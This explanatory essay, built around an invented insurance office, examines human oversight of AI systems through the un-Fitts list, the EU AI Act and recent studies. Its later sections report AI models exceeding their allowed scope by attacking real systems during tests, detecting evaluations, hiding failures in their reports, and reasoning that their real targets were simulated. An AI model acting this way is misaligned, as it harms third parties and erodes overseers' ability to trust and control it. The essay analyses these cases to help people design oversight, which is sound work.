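In the invented insurance office, the AI system decides each claim and a person approves or changes the decision. Many organisations supervise AI this way. Companies that sell AI agents, programs that carry out a long series of steps on their own, have them stop to ask the user's permission. This arrangement divides tasks as the Fitts list encourages, although it looks like teamwork. It assigns deciding to the machine, which is faster at it, and judgment to the person.

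The person's share can shrink to very little. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on Baum and Laux to distinguish being part of a process from overseeing it. Someone whose approval the process needs before it can produce anything is part of it, while an overseer stands outside it and can prevent, change or override what it produces. A checker who approves every claim out of habit is still part of the process but is not overseeing it.

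### What the law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. They must also be able to override a decision and stop the system safely.

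The EU AI Act's human oversight requirements do not apply yet, because an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The oversight duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for the systems in Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Regulators will also need a way to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

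In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise the thinking behind many such rules. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after the nickname of the Fitts list. Lawmakers see that algorithms are brittle and bad at context while people are flexible, so they add a person to the process to compensate. But the combination has faults that neither has alone, and the rules seldom address them.

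One of their cases is the American destroyer USS John McCain, which hit another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards and let control of the steering pass unnoticed from one station to another. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

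A human reviewer may still reduce errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program that accused people of fraud, sometimes without any human involvement. An audit found that 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers seem to have helped, even though they let through many false accusations.

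Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what role the person should play, and they list nine possibilities. In the insurance office, a checker whose role is to catch errors needs to see the original claim form. If her role is to give claimants a reason, she needs time to telephone them. If the office mainly wants someone to blame, her competence doesn't matter. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that these arrangements often fail in ways the person can't control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

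### The machine limits in 2026

The un-Fitts list gives a more definite answer to what the person is for, provided machines still have the four limits it describes.

Machines are much more sensitive to context than they were in 2002. The navigation system had no category for a carsick child, but a language model can take account of the child as soon as somebody mentions it. Some models also pick up context that nobody mentions, such as the fact that somebody is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test of whether it behaves as intended. In earlier AISI testing cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80%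 of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

Neither figure measures how often a model suspects a test when there isn't one, so some of this may be general suspicion rather than an ability to detect tests. Either way, a system that recognises the insurance manager's mocked-up form as a trial may handle it differently from real claims, so he should also check a sample of its ordinary work.

People still can't rely on machines to recognise that something is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe how language models present invented content as fact, and how agents can give reports that conceal their own failures. A model that guesses less when it doesn't know the answer is easier to oversee.

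The insurance system gets 20 claims in 100 wrong on the new form. If it guessed at a hypothetical 5% of those 20, it would guess at 1 and pass 19 to a person. If it guessed at 60%, it would guess at 12 and pass on 8. However, a system can pass on a claim only if it can tell that it doesn't know something. If the company has changed what a field on the form means, the system can misread that field without any sign that information is missing.

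AI systems also seem to have become better at adapting. In 2023, Crootof and colleagues wrote that even the most advanced systems quickly failed when the task or context changed slightly. Mitchell and colleagues describe how developers now build agents to work across different uses and contexts without step-by-step instructions. Because these agents are so flexible, nobody can list everything they might do, so tests before release can't cover every way they might fail.

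The last limit, that machines are not "aware" that their model of the world is only a model, has held up better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models found evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on. Such cases seem rare, since Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

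Repairing a machine's ontology has also changed. In the hardware shop, somebody added a category to a list. A learned model forms its categories during training, so there is no list to add to. People can instead retrain it, rewrite the instructions it receives with each task, or supply the missing fact. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts retraining and redesign as interventions, alongside correcting a single output. The insurance office might only need to add a paragraph explaining the new fields. It would then have to test the system on a batch of new forms, because nobody can tell from reading the paragraph whether the model will apply it properly.

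### Are people "not limited"?

The un-Fitts list describes people as "not limited" in these respects, but also describes their sensitivity to context as driven by knowledge and attention. Overseers often lack one or the other. Bainbridge warned that attention fades during passive monitoring, and Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets make the problem worse when they reward quick acceptance of the AI's output.

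Knowledge doesn't fully protect people either. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system if they saw its decision before forming their own. They also cite interviews with experienced programmers who supervised coding agents. The programmers trusted that an agent would follow its stated plan and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Interviews can reveal such habits but can't measure how many errors programmers miss because of them.

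Overseers may also have too little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers chose the time limit, so it doesn't show how long overseers get at work, but an employer who buys AI to save time has a reason to set an equally strict one.

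People can also have a wrong model of the world. In Anthropic's four incidents, the people running the tests believed the models were offline. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

### What an overseer needs

The machine's remaining limits and the overseer's own limits suggest that she needs four things. These are inferences from the list and the evidence above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

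The person overseeing an AI system needs signals that show where it is likely to go wrong, because a bad decision can look like a good one. A system that processes insurance claims could mark the decisions in which it has low confidence, and a simple program could compare each claim form with the previous version and warn her when the layout changes. The second signal is valuable because it doesn't depend on the AI system detecting a problem.

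The checker also needs time. With seven working hours, she has about four minutes for each of 100 claims. If the office takes on 300 because the AI system is fast, she has 84 seconds for each. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention, which helps with tiredness but not with a workload that is too large for anyone.

Practice maintains the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. For example, the checker could decide ten claims each morning before seeing the system's answers. She could then compare her decisions with the system's, and the manager could regularly measure how often they differ.

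Finally, the overseer needs the power to redirect the machine. She should be able to change its decisions, stop it, and get somebody to correct the cause of a repeated mistake so that she doesn't have to fix it every day.

Existing frameworks address many of the same points. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues use four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective overseer. Gaube and colleagues developed their framework with researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law.

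| What the overseer needs | Article 14 | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals of the machine's limits | Understanding of its capacities and limitations | Enough knowledge to recognise risks | Information that is available, noticeable and correctly interpreted |
| Time | Not mentioned | Self-control, which tiredness weakens | Time and effort available |
| Practice | Not mentioned | Not a separate condition | Skills and expertise |
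| Power to redirect | Ability to override or stop the system | Power to intervene | Authority, and an action that is feasible |
| Willingness | Not mentioned | Intention to do the job properly | Willingness to act |

Gaube and colleagues also explain who should correct the cause of errors. In their division of roles, one person corrects single outputs, developers look for patterns over weeks and retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. The insurance checker can't retrain the system, so she needs a quick way to reach someone who can.

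Both research frameworks include willingness, but it can't be derived from the un-Fitts list because the list concerns what people are able to do. A bored overseer may be able to do the job but unwilling to do it.

### Three months of oversight work

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues studied this problem by following eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students discussed their exercises with an AI assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

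In week 9 the researchers introduced a new interface. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, send messages to students and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions in response to the tutors' comments, telling it to keep explanations short and give away less in its hints.

The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they disliked the repetition and couldn't see whether their comments helped anyone. One complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They were also unsure how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that what seemed to be a problem in one chat seemed the opposite in another.

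Seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher after using the new interface, and the eighth rated it the same. They valued being able to choose conversations, and sharing them created "a sense of community". But all except one rated the work's connection to other people the same as before or lower, and they still doubted that their comments mattered.

They had good reason to doubt it, because their comments changed the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues conclude that interface design can't make up for a missing link between an overseer's corrections and the system's behaviour. The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show how common the problem is, and it examined how the work felt rather than how many faults the tutors caught. Still, the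 insurance manager could easily act on this finding by telling the checker each week what her corrections had changed.

### A machine that does not act on correction

After the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions, at least one tutor noticed a difference in its behaviour. The un-Fitts list assumes that machines respond like this, that they go wrong because they lack something, such as context or a category, and do better when people supply it. This is true of the hardware shop's stock program, but not always of the AI models of 2026.

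In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though no harm resulted.

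When AISI later replayed the scenario in simulation, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

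These researchers were studying the model's behaviour, not the un-Fitts list, so applying their results to the list is an inference. According to the list, a machine that misjudges its context needs a person to correct it. In the replay, the model had the relevant fact and could often state the consequence when asked, but it attacked anyway. More context would not obviously have helped, and the list has no entry for a machine that has the right information and doesn't act on it.

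The replay was a simulation, so a model that doubted the target was real had reached the right answer, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. That seems right, because the model had reasoned the same way during the original incident, when the people were real. The result doesn't show that models ignore direct orders, because telling a model a fact is different from ordering it to stop. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's tests, but they also said more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

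Even so, an overseer's power to redirect a machine shouldn't depend on its cooperation. AISI holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the same principle applies in an office. The insurance company's payment system could hold each payment until the checker releases it with a password the AI system can't access. Her stop button should cut the AI system off from the claims rather than send it a message asking it to stop. She should judge the AI system by what it has done with past claims, because its answers about what it would do may not match its actions.

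Sometimes there is too much for people to read. For its wider search, Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out. An office that uses one AI system to check another also relies on the checking system's cooperation, so someone should still read a random sample of the cases it has cleared.
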